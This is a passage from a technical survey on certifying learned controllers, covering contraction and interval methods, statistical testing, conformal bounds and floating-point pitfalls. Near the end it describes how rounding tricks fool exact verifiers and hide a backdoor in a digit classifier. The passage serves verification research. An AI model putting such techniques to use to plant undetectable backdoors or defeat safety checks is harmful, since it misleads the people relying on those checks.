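For a controller that has to follow many different trajectories, a contraction metric is more convenient than a Lyapunov function, which concerns a single target. But the contraction condition is difficult to check because it involves a matrix at every state. In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) uses intervals to bound each entry of that matrix over a box of states. He then replaces every off-diagonal entry with its largest possible absolute value and checks that the resulting matrix has no positive eigenvalue. This is fast because it takes one eigenvalue calculation per box, but it can reject valid certificates. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix in which every entry is −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but changing the off-diagonal entries to +1 creates an eigenvalue of 1.

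Three months later, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, removed this source of looseness. They find the worst matrix within the intervals exactly, using an older theorem that reduces the number of cases from 2^(n²) to 2ⁿ for n states. For ten states, that is 1,024 cases instead of more than 10³⁰, and a GPU can check them in parallel. They also rearrange the condition so that interval bounds lose less of the dependence between its terms. In their one-dimensional example, the usual form gives an upper bound of 1.5, which is too high to prove the condition, and the rearranged form gives 0, which is just low enough.

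Both methods use certified training on a region that grows each time the bounds reach zero.

| | Pendulum (Davydov) | Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 10 |
| Controller's hidden layers | 2 × 16 units | 2 × 32 units |
| Limit on commands | 4 times the torque that holds the arm horizontal | None |
| Final region | Angle ±160°, speed ±5.33 | Positions ±10, velocities ±5, thrust within a third of gravity's pull, roll and pitch ±22.5°, yaw ±90° |
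| Boxes | 256 at first, more if training stalls | 100, splitting only roll and pitch |
| Training | 20,000 epochs | 10,479 steps in 644 seconds on a desktop computer |

The step from two states to ten is large, but these regions are not regions of attraction. A pendulum that is at its maximum permitted angle and still moving outwards leaves the region immediately, whatever the controller does. Davydov's derivation also sets the contraction rate c to zero for simplicity, which by itself proves only that distances between trajectories don't grow. His pendulum has twelve times the available torque of the one Yang and colleagues certified, which makes it much easier to control.

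For the quadrotor, the guarantee applies to starting states close enough to the reference trajectory that the state provably stays in the region. Training allowed the metric to weight some directions up to 50 times as heavily as others in squared distance, so ordinary distance can grow by a factor of √50, or about 7, before it shrinks. At the certified rate of c = 0.1 per second, it may take almost 20 seconds until the quadrotor is provably closer to the reference than at the start.

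The same factor limits how far from the reference the quadrotor may start. If the reference hovers level in the middle of the region, the nearest limits are those on roll and pitch, at 0.39 radians. The paper's simple estimate then covers starts within 0.39/7.07 ≈ 0.056 of the reference, measured over all ten states together. Even if only the position is off, the error can be at most 0.056, although the region extends to 10 in every direction. A calculation with the learned metric itself might certify starts farther away, but it would require finding shortest paths in ten dimensions.

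In simulation, the controller did far better than this. Some runs from 100 random starts throughout the region left it, but the controller brought them back and they converged to the reference. Harapanahalli and colleagues list a proof of invariance and limits on the commands as future work.

### Quadratic constraints from robust control

Methods from robust control theory can avoid boxes by replacing each nonlinear function in the loop with a quadratic inequality that the function's input and output always satisfy. Yin, Seiler and Arcak applied this idea to neural controllers, using such inequalities to describe every activation function in the network.

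For example, let the plant be x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − q(k) and the controller q = tanh(x), a smooth function that levels off at 1. For x between −1 and 1, the ratio q/x lies between 0.76 and 1, so

(q − 0.76x)·(x − q) ≥ 0

To prove stability with V = x², it is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 for which

(1.2x − q)² − x² + λ·(q − 0.76x)·(x − q) < 0

for every x and q that are not both zero. The first two terms are the change in V, and the last one is never negative for the real controller, so V must fall. Here λ = 1.3 works. For a whole network, each unit contributes its own inequality and multiplier, and V becomes a quadratic function with unknown coefficients. The search for all these numbers is a linear matrix inequality, which standard optimisation software solves without splitting the domain.

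The method is conservative because the proof covers every function that satisfies the inequalities, including functions that change over time. If x may take any value, q/x can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The inequality then also allows q = 0, which means no control, so the proof fails. The bounds on each unit therefore depend on a limited domain and become looser as that domain grows. A quadratic V can also certify only ellipsoids, which may fit the region of attraction badly.

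The Keep-Close method uses the same techniques to bound the distance between a neural control loop and an ideal one. In the journal version, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) write the difference between the network's outputs at two states as a slope multiplied by the difference between the states. The network then appears in the equations only as a varying coefficient and a remaining error. For the robot arm, the new bound on the integrated deviation is 4.0 percent.

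The second test case is a lander descending through the Martian atmosphere, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 units. The bounds on deviation from the ideal loop are between 10 and 20 percent for the three position coordinates and between 1 and 2.5 percent for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings from more than 8 kilometres away, the final error reached 170 metres in one horizontal direction and 460 metres in the other. One of the published simulations is labelled a failed landing even though its trajectory stays within the bounds, so meeting bounds this wide is evidently not enough for a safe landing.

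The bounds have two further weaknesses. The limits on the nonlinear terms come from plots, as in the 2022 version. Zenati and Aouf also use the bound on the integrated error to draw a band that the arm's angle should never leave. This is not valid, because the angle can briefly leave the band while adding little to the integral.

### Inheriting the margin of a trusted controller

If a trusted controller already has a certificate with some margin, the guarantee can extend to a network that imitates it closely enough. The only new proof needed is an open-loop bound on the difference between the two controllers' commands. Schwan and colleagues use this approach in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*. In the example loop with an exact estimate, the network's command must stay within 0.175 of the trusted −0.7x to keep the final deviation within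 0.35.

This test treats every difference from the trusted command as harmful. A network that outputs −1.2x would bring the state to the target in a single step, but it fails the test because its command differs from the trusted one by 0.5 at x = 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.175. The calculation also assumes that the difference pushes the state in the worst direction at every step. The method suits networks meant to imitate and replace a slow controller, but is of little use for a network that has learned a better strategy.

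### Safe envelopes in differential dynamic logic

A control envelope is less restrictive than a single trusted controller because it specifies a set of permitted commands for each state. For example, a car that is closing in on the car ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to remove the difference in speed. If the gap is 70 metres, the car may coast for one second, which leaves 50 metres. If the gap is 50 metres, coasting for a second would leave only 30, so the envelope permits only braking. A network may choose any permitted command, such as one that saves fuel or makes the ride smoother.

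*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects such envelopes to neural networks with a method called VerSAILLE. An engineer first uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that interact with differential equations, to prove that every controller obeying the envelope is safe for unlimited time. This proof uses an invariant set of states. The software then derives a formula for the commands the envelope permits. If a verifier proves that the network's command satisfies this formula at every state in the invariant set, the safety proof carries over to the network, so the verifier doesn't need to compute how the plant evolves over time.

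The formula is usually nonlinear, since braking distance grows with the square of speed, but most exact verifiers for ReLU networks accept only linear constraints. A second algorithm, Mosaic, therefore encloses the nonlinear constraints between linear ones and passes the resulting problems to an existing verifier. This approximation can produce false violations, so Mosaic checks each reported violation exactly on the surrounding region where the network is linear. The check is a small problem because it involves only the network's inputs. For the aircraft example below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 problems, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

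The main test was a version of the vertical collision-avoidance system, with one network of 270 ReLU units for each previous advisory. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds away. Of the eight networks, the two used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time, meaning that their advisories never lead to a collision from a state in the invariant set. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks are unsafe, and listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network first issues an advisory to climb and then reverses it to a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

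The two proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict" and apply only to level intruders. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the intruder climbs or descends. In another test, they trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that rare sequences of gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its domain.

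VerSAILLE can reject a safe network when the envelope or the invariant set is too conservative. The network may issue a command that the envelope forbids but still avoid a collision through its later commands, or it may violate the envelope only in states that the real loop never reaches. The method also requires a suitable envelope that has already been proved safe. Such proofs exist for car following and aircraft encounters, where a few equations describe the motion well, but a new plant may need an expert to write a new proof.

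## Bounds that hold with a stated probability

When none of these proofs succeeds, engineers can run the closed loop many times under random conditions and count the failures. These tests support a claim about how often the loop fails, which is weaker than a worst-case bound.

In simulations of the early ACAS Xu prototype with changing vertical separation, about one random encounter in 20 million ended in a collision. This failure probability depends on how the simulator draws its encounters. A tester who saw no collision in a batch of 1.5 million encounters could claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 2 in a million. The 95 percent measures the strength of the test evidence, not the safety of the aircraft. A worst-case bound would rule out a collision in every encounter in the operating domain, but Bak and Tran's counterexamples show that collisions can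 occur. If encounters like these became common in traffic, the failure probability would rise even though the networks stayed the same.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that every run fails independently with the same probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 2,995,

0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.04996

If the true failure probability p is above 0.001, the chance of 2,995 runs without a failure is less than 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 2,995 runs can therefore claim p ≤ 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. For a small bound b, claiming p ≤ b takes about 3/b failure-free runs at 95 percent confidence, or 4.6/b at 99 percent.

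One failure raises the number of runs required from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the engineers retrain the network after the failure, they have to start the count again from zero, because the new weights define a different function. The runs must also resemble the conditions in which the network will operate, since three thousand landings in clear weather provide very little evidence about how it performs in fog.

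If a continuously running system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failure is e^(−λT). Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit regulators use for catastrophic failures in airliners, therefore requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

### Ultra-reliability and its limits

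Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out the consequences for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. If the software processes ten inputs per second, its failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

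Reliability growth models extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only systems that rarely receive inputs. A program that receives one input per hour in operation would need 32 years of testing at ten inputs per second. Flight controls already receive at least ten inputs per second in operation, so testing them at that rate would save no time.

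Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the probability of t further hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours, is

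t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer puts the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight at about 1 percent and the probability of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50 percent. The observer must see 10⁹ failure-free hours before expecting a median of 10⁹ more hours until the first failure.

A stronger prior belief in the system's reliability shortens the test, but that belief needs its own evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer must more or less believe in the million-hour median before testing begins. A mathematical proof could justify such a belief, although they point out that proofs can contain errors and apply only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings.

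Two independently developed versions of the software can fail together much more often than their individual failure rates suggest, because some inputs are harder than others. If each version fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. Suppose instead that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 1 percent of those, independently of the other, and on no other inputs. Each version still fails on one input in 10,000, but both now fail on one in a million, a hundred times as often. Both of the 1993 papers reject the assumption of independence, and Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which diverse versions improved reliability by much less than independence would imply.

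Simulation changes part of this argument, because a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors would cover 3 billion hours in about twelve days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but argue that the limit then comes from doubts about the test harness, which supplies the inputs, and the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct.

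A small doubt about the simulator can dominate the estimated failure rate. Suppose the runs support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits an effect that raises the rate to 10⁻⁵. The expected failure rate is then about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the figure from the test, and more simulated hours would not reduce it. If the control loop uses a camera, the simulator's images raise the same doubt as the camera models described earlier. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend stating a limit together with the confidence in it, and they reject a single numerical ceiling for all systems.

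### Hoeffding's inequality on whole runs

Many learned controllers miss their accuracy target now and then, so a test has to allow for some failures. Hoeffding's inequality does this for any number of independent runs. If μ is the true probability of success and μ̂ is the share of successes in n runs, then

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²)

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, applied the inequality to a network that controls the coolant flow of a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor has two states, temperature and concentration, and its desired operating point is unstable. They designed a model predictive controller that provably tolerates any command error up to η = 0.0051, on a coolant scale from 0 to 2, and then trained the network on 1.6 million of its commands.

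In each test run, the reactor started at a random state and the network steered it to a small region around the target, where a simple linear controller provably works. A run counted as a success if the network's command stayed within η of the predictive controller's command at every state visited. By the earlier proof, every successful run is stable and respects the limits on state and command.

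Each run counts as a single sample here because the states within a run depend on one another. Also, testing separate states would measure the share of states at which the network misses its target, not the share of runs that contain a miss. If a network misses its target at 0.1 percent of states and a run visits 200 states, up to a fifth of runs may contain a miss.

The network succeeded in 99.87 percent of 34,980 runs, which leaves about 45 failures. With a 1 percent chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives

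ε = √(ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 34,980)) ≈ 0.0087

and 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.990. With 99 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of runs from random starting states are therefore stable and within limits. The whole procedure, including the generation of the training data, took about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The network computes a command in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the original controller.

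The published procedure has a statistical flaw. If the test fails, the procedure adds runs and tests again until the network passes or the number of runs reaches a maximum. Hoeffding's inequality requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, and each repeated test gives a bad network another chance to pass. Correcting for ten tests would raise ε to 0.0104 and lower the guaranteed success rate to 98.8 percent. The conclusion still holds in this case because Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound when failures are rare. An exact binomial calculation with 45 failures supports a success rate of 99.8 percent at the same confidence, which is more than high enough to allow for the repeated tests.

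The claim applies to starting states drawn uniformly from the region where the predictive controller has a solution. All the failing states could lie in one corner of that region. If the reactor usually restarted from that corner, it could fail far more than 1 percent of the time.

*Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) reviews later uses of the inequality for such controllers. In one of these, *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) gives each run half a point for stability and half for respecting the constraints, then treats the average score as a limit on the probability of achieving both. The average can overstate that probability. If every run is stable and 2 percent violate a constraint, the average is 0.99, but only 98 percent of runs achieve both.

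### Conformal prediction

Hertneck and colleagues had to set the permitted error before the test, whereas conformal prediction computes an error bound from the test runs.

Suppose engineers run a loop 99 times and record the largest estimation error in each run. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest as their bound. Now they run the loop once more. If the 100 runs are statistically alike, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in order of size. With probability 95/100 it takes one of the lowest 95 places, and then it does not exceed the bound. In general, n calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α give the bound at rank

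k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 99.9 percent bound needs a rank of at most n, so it takes at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 it is the largest error seen. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or about the network. In the example loop, if the 95th smallest error is 0.25, the final deviation in a new run stays within 0.35 with probability at least 95 percent.

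The runs have to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) meets this condition by testing a fixed neural controller on complete runs with independent random starts and disturbances. Successive readings within one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the previous one. Runs on a machine that wears out during testing are not exchangeable either.

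Some methods compute a separate conformal bound for each time step and add up the chances of a miss, which is called a union bound. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) does this for a learned controller. For 95 percent coverage over 50 steps, each step needs a 99.9 percent bound, which requires 999 runs. Scoring each run by its largest error requires only 19. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers both the union bound and a more efficient bound for whole trajectories.

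The 95 percent is also an average over all possible calibration sets. For a continuous error distribution, 44 percent of calibration sets of 99 runs produce a bound that covers fewer than 95 percent of future runs, and 2.5 percent produce one that covers fewer than 90 percent. An engineer who calibrates once and deploys a thousand machines relies on a single calibration set for all of them. Using the 98th smallest error as the bound instead of the 95th reduces the chance of covering fewer than 95 percent of future runs from 44 to 4 percent.

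The table shows the fewest runs needed to support each limit if none fail. Limits from the first two methods hold with 95 percent confidence. Conformal prediction needs fewer runs because its guarantee holds only on average.

| Limit on failure probability | Zero-failure rule | Hoeffding's inequality | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 738 | 19 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 18,445 | 99 |
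| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 1.8 million | 999 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 billion |

### When the controller acts on the bound

A controller can use an error bound to keep a larger distance from danger when its estimate is less reliable. Lin and colleagues took the error limits as given and analysed the worst case within them. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, obtain the limit by conformal prediction. Their simulated vehicle moves in a plane between round obstacles with a radius of 2. It measures only its position, with noise, and a conventional observer estimates its position and velocity. In 500 calibration runs with known true states, the error bound for 95 percent coverage was 0.0742. The controller treats every obstacle as slightly larger, by an amount based on this bound. The vehicle then avoids the real obstacles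 for five seconds with probability at least 95 percent, provided the other assumed limits hold, such as the limit on how fast the error can grow between readings.

The bound depends on the disturbances in the calibration runs, which varied randomly and largely cancelled out. The observer never corrects its velocity estimate, so a constant disturbance of 0.1, the largest permitted, would build up a velocity error of 0.5 in five seconds, nearly seven times the bound. A worst-case analysis would have to include this constant disturbance.

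In this example, acting on the bound does not change the errors, because the plant and the observer receive the same command and its effect cancels. In most loops, however, a new controller takes the system to new states, where the network may be less accurate, so the calibration runs and the new runs are no longer exchangeable.

The estimator with the false equilibrium, which reads 0.571 too low between 0.75 and 0.85, shows how a conformal bound can fail when the controller changes. Suppose all runs start between 0.9 and 1. With the original controller, u = −0.7x̂, the state jumps past the faulty stretch, so every calibration run has zero error and the conformal bound is zero. The engineers then switch to a gentler controller, u = −0.3x̂, which removes only 10 percent of a deviation per step. From any start in the range, the state now drifts into the faulty stretch, where the low reading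 causes it to move back out, and it ends up alternating between about 0.90 and 0.81 forever. Every new run therefore has a nonzero error and violates the bound.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the safety margin itself causes the failure. The safe states are x ≥ 0. The learned model predicts that a command u changes the state at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)·u, which has the opposite sign. During calibration the controller always sends −0.3, so the state rises and every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90 percent of runs. A new controller allows for an error of this size by sending 1.34 − 0.5x, which the model predicts will push the state firmly upwards. The command actually pushes the state down, and every run becomes unsafe within two seconds.

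Their criticism applies to *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025), which calibrates a model-error bound once and builds it into the controller. The guarantee would hold if the controller were fixed before calibration, but the controller depends on the bound. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the margin in rounds. In each round they run the current controller, compute a conformal bound q, and choose the next margin so that

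r_new = q + κ·|r_new − r_old|

Here κ limits how much the model error can change when the margin changes by 1. The extra term covers the shift that the update will cause. The method also uses a higher rank than usual, so that the claim holds for most individual calibration sets. With 200 runs and a target of 90 percent, it uses the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st, which the standard formula gives.

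In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, a margin calibrated once covered the model error in only 66.8 percent of runs, below the target of 90 percent. Recalibrating in every round without the extra term reached 87.2 percent, and the full method reached 99.8 percent. None of the three methods hit an obstacle, so violating the error bound does not necessarily lead to an accident. Calibrating once worked well in a second test with a pendulum. The experiments show that the shift can be large enough to matter, but the guarantee depends on a valid κ. Computing κ from Lipschitz constants gives a limit that grows exponentially with the length of the run, and estimating it from data lowers the confidence.

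Another approach reweights the calibration runs according to how likely each would be under the new controller. If no run is more than five times as likely as before, a failure probability of 0.1 percent can rise to at most 0.5 percent. The ratio can multiply across steps, so a factor of 1.1 per step becomes about 117 after fifty steps. Two deterministic controllers usually have no finite ratio, since they produce different runs from the same start. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate in practice. It therefore makes the largest permitted ratio a setting that limits how far a new controller may depart from an initial safe one. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) objects that this method controls risk only on average, so a particular deployment can still exceed the risk limit.

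### Searching for rare failures

Almost all random tests of a reliable control loop end without a failure. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search algorithm to choose the disturbances at every step of a simulation. The algorithm receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely path to failure.

Let the example loop start at its target, and suppose that the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. A failure is a state of 1 or more after four steps, where

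x(4) = −0.7·(e(3) + 0.5·e(2) + 0.25·e(1) + 0.125·e(0))

The most likely sequence of errors that reaches 1 is −0.13, −0.27, −0.54 and −1.08. The errors double at each step because the loop halves the effect of earlier ones. Four equal errors of −0.76 also reach 1, but that sequence is almost 80 times less likely. A search would return the first sequence, which engineers can use to see where the loop is weak but not to estimate how often it fails.

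Importance sampling estimates the frequency. It draws the errors from a distribution g in which failures are common, for example one centred on the path just found. Each failing run then counts in proportion to how likely its errors were under the original distribution f:

p ≈ (1/n)·Σ f(e)/g(e), summed over the failing runs

In this example the failure probability is 1.8 in 100,000. To estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, ordinary simulation needs about 5.6 million runs and importance sampling needs about 470.

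The saving depends on having found every important kind of failure. Suppose that the state must also stay above −0.8, and that the search has found only the path to 1. The loop breaks the lower limit with a probability of 47 in 100,000, but the shifted simulation almost never reaches that limit. Its estimate remains at 1.8 in 100,000, while the true total is 27 times as high. The standard error computed from the runs is still about 10 percent. The formula is correct on average because a run that reached the lower limit would receive an enormous weight, but in practice nobody simulates enough runs to see one.

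Mixing in ordinary runs offers some protection, limited by the zero-failure rule. If no new kind of failure occurs in 3,000 ordinary runs, such a failure could still have a probability of 0.001, more than fifty times the estimate.

A worst-case proof for part of the domain can narrow this gap. Suppose a reachability tool proves the loop safe from starting states that make up 99 percent of operation. If 2,995 runs from the remaining states produce no failures, the failure probability there is at most 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, and the overall failure probability is at most one in 100,000. Random tests of the whole domain would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to support the same claim.

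## When the running system differs from the verified model

A worst-case proof describes a mathematical model of the control loop. It applies to the machine itself only if five premises hold:

1. The deployed network computes the function that the verifier analysed, apart from rounding errors that the proof allows for.
2. The verifier has no bug that makes it report a false claim as verified.
3. The real plant belongs to the model class M, and the disturbances stay within W.
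4. The sensors' errors stay within the limits that the proof assumes.
5. Readings and commands arrive when the model says they do.

Mathematics can in principle settle the first two. The other three concern physical equipment, so engineers can test them but not prove them.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verifiers model networks using real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) the representable numbers are 2 apart. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0, because the sum rounds back down to 16,777,216. If it subtracts first, the result is 1.

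This can defeat a proof about the example loop. Take an estimator with one hidden unit:

h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216),  x̂ = h − 16,777,216

For x between −1 and 1 the unit is always on, so x̂ equals x in real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard note that verifiers typically merge such units with the next layer to save time. Doing so here would cancel the two constants and give the correct result that the real-number function is exact. In single precision, however, the deployed network outputs 0 for every x from −0.5 to 1. The controller then sends no command, so a deviation of 0.5 grows by 20 percent per step and leaves the domain after four. In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, the same weights give an error below two billionths.

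Ordinary training rarely produces such weights. Rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny, and they matter most when a claim holds with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in image classifiers. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify, an exact verifier, could only just prove that no small change to the image would alter the network's answer. They then applied the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and shifted the resulting pixels at random by less than a millionth. In 82 of 320 cases, the running network gave a different answer on an image covered by MIPVerify's proof.

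Between 6 and 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images gave a false proof, depending on which of five standard routines computed the network's convolutions. Anyone who proves a property of a network therefore needs to specify which program will run the network.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding error in the verifier's calculations instead. Their network contains a unit that adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The deployed network performs these operations in an order that gives 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to an optimisation program, which may perform them in another order and get 0. MIPVerify then misses every input on which the unit matters. They tried 8,500 parameter settings with three optimisation programs, and every run wrongly reported that no violation existed. They also used the unit to hide a backdoor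 in a classifier of handwritten digits. Slightly brightening a pixel in the top left corner would activate the backdoor.

Loose bounds do not reliably protect against rounding errors either. CROWN could not prove any of Jia and Rinard's darkened images safe, so it made no false claims about them, but it did make false claims about a network they built to induce them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that multiplies a network's Lipschitz constant by the permitted change in the input. It computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked correctness proof. On normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual limits on input change.

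Murray then added a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the estimator above. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual limit, but a search found real counterexamples for 24 of them. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the search found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent. Murray also describes an attack by Szász and colleagues that is triggered by the computer running the network, which behaves differently when the order of addition or the precision changes.

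Most of these failures require someone to choose the inputs or weights deliberately, so a manufacturer that trains its own controller is less exposed than one that buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to check it. But the estimator above would fail in the same way if its large constants had arisen by accident, and a verifier that ignores rounding could not detect the problem.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

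Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculations. The verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true value always lies between them. PyRAT works this way. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, CORA, NNV and several other leading tools as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. Most verifier competition results therefore don't account for a small possible rounding error, which could matter when a claim holds by only a narrow margin but matters little otherwise.

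The deployed network needs a separate bound. If it multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products in any order, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)·Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

plus a minute allowance for numbers very close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. With 1,000 inputs, the error is at most 0.006 percent of the sum of the products' sizes. In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, the bound is 63 percent and of little use.

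Each layer also passes on the errors of earlier layers. Murray bounds the accumulated deviation layer by layer and checks that no number becomes too large for the format. A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together, as the estimator above does from −1 to 0 at x = −0.5. Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds the rounding error twice, once at the tested input and once at the nearby input that the claim covers. The earlier argument for proving an error bound with a grid of tests needs the same correction. If rounding can change an estimator's output by at most D, an error bound of ε obtained by testing the deployed network becomes ε + 2D.

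The share of certificates lost to this allowance varies widely. Murray's certifier lost none in double precision. In single precision, with extra measurements to tighten the bounds, it kept at least 98 percent of its verified and correctly classified images on four of five image networks, and 77 percent on the CIFAR-10 network. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, kept almost all of its images on one network but between 1 and 70 percent on the other four, even in a setting that accounted for less rounding than it should have. Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not. The method also excludes activation functions such as tanh, whose computed values are themselves rounded, and special hardware that combines several operations.

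Integer networks avoid most of the problem. If every weight and every layer input is a whole number between −127 and 127, each product of the two is at most 16,129 in size. A 32-bit integer can hold the exact sum of more than 130,000 such products, whatever order they are added in. The engineer has to verify the integer network itself, because converting the weights changes the function. The engineer also has to specify exactly how each layer scales its sums back to small numbers. Jia and Rinard recommended this approach, but noted that there was much less research on training and verifying integer networks than ordinary ones. Bak and Tran used a related idea in their analysis of ACAS Xu, rounding the network's inputs to a finite grid.

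A simpler remedy is to verify a slightly stronger claim than needed, for example an error limit of 0.24 instead of 0.25. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because nobody knows how large the verifier's own error might be. In this example, the guarantee becomes valid once someone has proved that all the rounding errors together stay below 0.01.

### Bugs in the verifier

A modern verifier is a large program written for speed, and ordinary programming mistakes can make it unsound. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The mistake was hard to spot because no other tool had found a counterexample on that benchmark.

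Zhou and colleagues built a test with known answers by training networks to contain planted mistakes. For each chosen image, they picked a random point within the permitted range and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they attacked the network with standard search methods and trained it to answer correctly wherever an attack succeeded. They also trained on attacks from recent rounds to stop old weaknesses from reappearing. Finally, they discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of the remaining cases must be wrong.

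The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples, mixed with ordinary cases so that developers cannot assume every claim is false. It exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition used a version in which every claim is false. That version still catches false proofs, but it would not catch a tool that called every claim false. The SAT ReLU benchmark can catch both kinds of mistake because it has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. Passing such tests does not prove that a verifier is free of bugs.

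A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a much smaller program can check. A counterexample already works this way, because anyone can run the network on it. For a claim that holds, the proof has to show that no violation exists. Take the earlier estimator a − b, with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the claim that its error stays below 0.25. A violation would need

a − b − x ≥ 0.25

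The proof uses the two cases from the earlier example, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. For each case, it lists which equations to add or subtract so that the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.25, which is false. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x and that the arithmetic is correct. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the proof.

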